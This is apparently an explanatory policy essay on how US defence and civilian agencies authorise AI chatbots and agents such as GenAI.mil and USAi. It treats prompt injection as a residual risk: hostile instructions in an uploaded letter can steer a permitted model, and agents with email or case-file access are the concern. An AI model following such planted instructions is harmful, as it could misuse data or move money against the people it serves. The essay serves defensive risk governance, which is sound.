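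Because of this silence, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has explicitly accepted this risk. Officials may still have considered the weakness. Agencies rarely publish authorisation packages, and a former defence official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) said that models for the portal go through security testing involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency.

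The Department of Defense's (DoD) published advice would not require anyone to do so. Its *Pathway to AI Readiness* lists six risk questions for teams that plan to use AI, including who the authorising official is, but none mentions prompt injection. The DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* lets each part of the department choose how to carry out the existing requirements.

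### Civilian chatbots

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for US agencies, offers a chat service called USAi. According to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, the service began as a six-month trial in August 2025, and its safety measures included system prompts and guardrails.

GSA has published more about its own use of USAi than the defence department has about GenAI.mil. A privacy assessment by GSA (2026) names the system owner and security manager. A committee has approved general uses such as drafting letters and summarising documents. Any other system that connects to USAi through its programming interface needs its own approval for that use. This requirement separates a drafting tool like the first benefits assistant from one connected to case files, and that connection changes the risk most.

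Many of the risks that GSA describes come from honest users, who may enter too much personal information or assume that the tool suits every purpose. An honest user can also upload a letter containing hostile instructions. GSA lists encryption and access controls among the protections on its public website. These keep out people without permission to see the data, but they don't stop a model that has permission from following the wrong instructions.

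FedRAMP began to fast-track chatbots in August 2025. Its criteria include single sign-on, separation of customers' data, demand from at least five large agencies and the ability to meet the programme's requirements within two months (FedRAMP, 2025). None of the criteria concerns prompt injection, but they decide only which services are reviewed first, not which ones pass. In December 2025, GSA's *AI in action* (2025) forecast that the first three fast-tracked authorisations would come the following month, at the low impact level.

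In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the interface that lets agencies build its models into their own software. The company suggests using the interface in case management tools and services for citizens. It does not mention prompt injection in the announcement, although it had written four months earlier that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It does say that agencies must still decide whether to authorise each use. A benefits agency could therefore build any of the three assistants on the same certified service, and the certificate would not help it choose between them.

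British guidance is more direct. David C writes that risk owners need to know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk and that no product or appliance can fully remove it. The US agencies could state this in each public record without harm, since attackers already know it.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster approval argue that caution also harms people. Carroll quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who in 2026 listed the authority to operate among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Breaking Defense reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, told a conference that the military cannot take five to ten years to bring in something new.

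The best evidence for this side is the work the tools have already done. Military Times cites testimony to Congress that nine writers in an Army corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, which traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If AI saved 195 hours on each of the about 1,400 reports the department owed Congress in 2020, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 150 people.

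These figures come from officials who are promoting the tools, and they may not include the time people spend checking the results. They also describe drafting, which an accreditor using the table would approve quickly with modest conditions. They are a good reason not to make a drafting tool wait a year, but they do little to justify rushing the approval of an agent that can move money.

A long delay can also do less harm than its length suggests. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the addition of ChatGPT on 9 February, but personnel could not use it until 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing. Everyone on the portal had Gemini throughout, so the delay deprived them only of whatever ChatGPT offered beyond Gemini.

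Some delays do lead to deaths or financial losses, as with the unused software fixes that Carroll describes. An official who postpones or refuses a system could therefore record the expected harm from waiting next to the expected harm from an attack. This would make a lazy refusal as easy to notice as a careless approval. It would also help the benefits agency, which could approve the drafting assistant within weeks while it debated the case files.

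### The routine signature

Other critics fear that accepting the risk has become a formality. The most striking evidence comes from GenAI.mil, where personnel created nearly 3,000 agents a day in the first weeks, and no official could have considered what an attacker might do with each one. Officials can easily use an authorisation that covers all the agents to answer any question about them, as they did when they cited the Level 5 approval as evidence of safety.

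One could reasonably argue that an official doesn't need to review 103,000 agents individually if the platform limits them all in the same way. For example, if no agent can reach email or internal files, a single decision about those limits covers every agent that anyone builds on the platform.

Officials also refuse some systems. The Army blocked NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot with about 700,000 users across the Pentagon, over concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance", according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Yet the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* described the chatbot as compliant with the relevant requirements and cited independent assessments. Local decisions exist so that one service can reach its own conclusion about a system another has approved, as the Army did here.

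The reply depends on the limits staying in place, and there will be pressure to loosen them. The DefenseScoop account treats the lack of email access as a shortcoming, and users will presumably keep asking for it. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior defence research official, told a conference that the department will extend the newest models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes. Each of these changes would alter an answer to one of the three questions or make a bad answer more harmful, so each needs a new decision.

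The department could make those decisions manageable by having ordinary code sort the agents. When someone builds an agent, the software would check which sources it reads, which data it can open and which tools it can use. Agents within the approved limits would run at once. If the answer to all three questions was yes, the agent would wait for a person to sign off. Before signing, that person would have to write down the worst thing an outsider could make the agent do.
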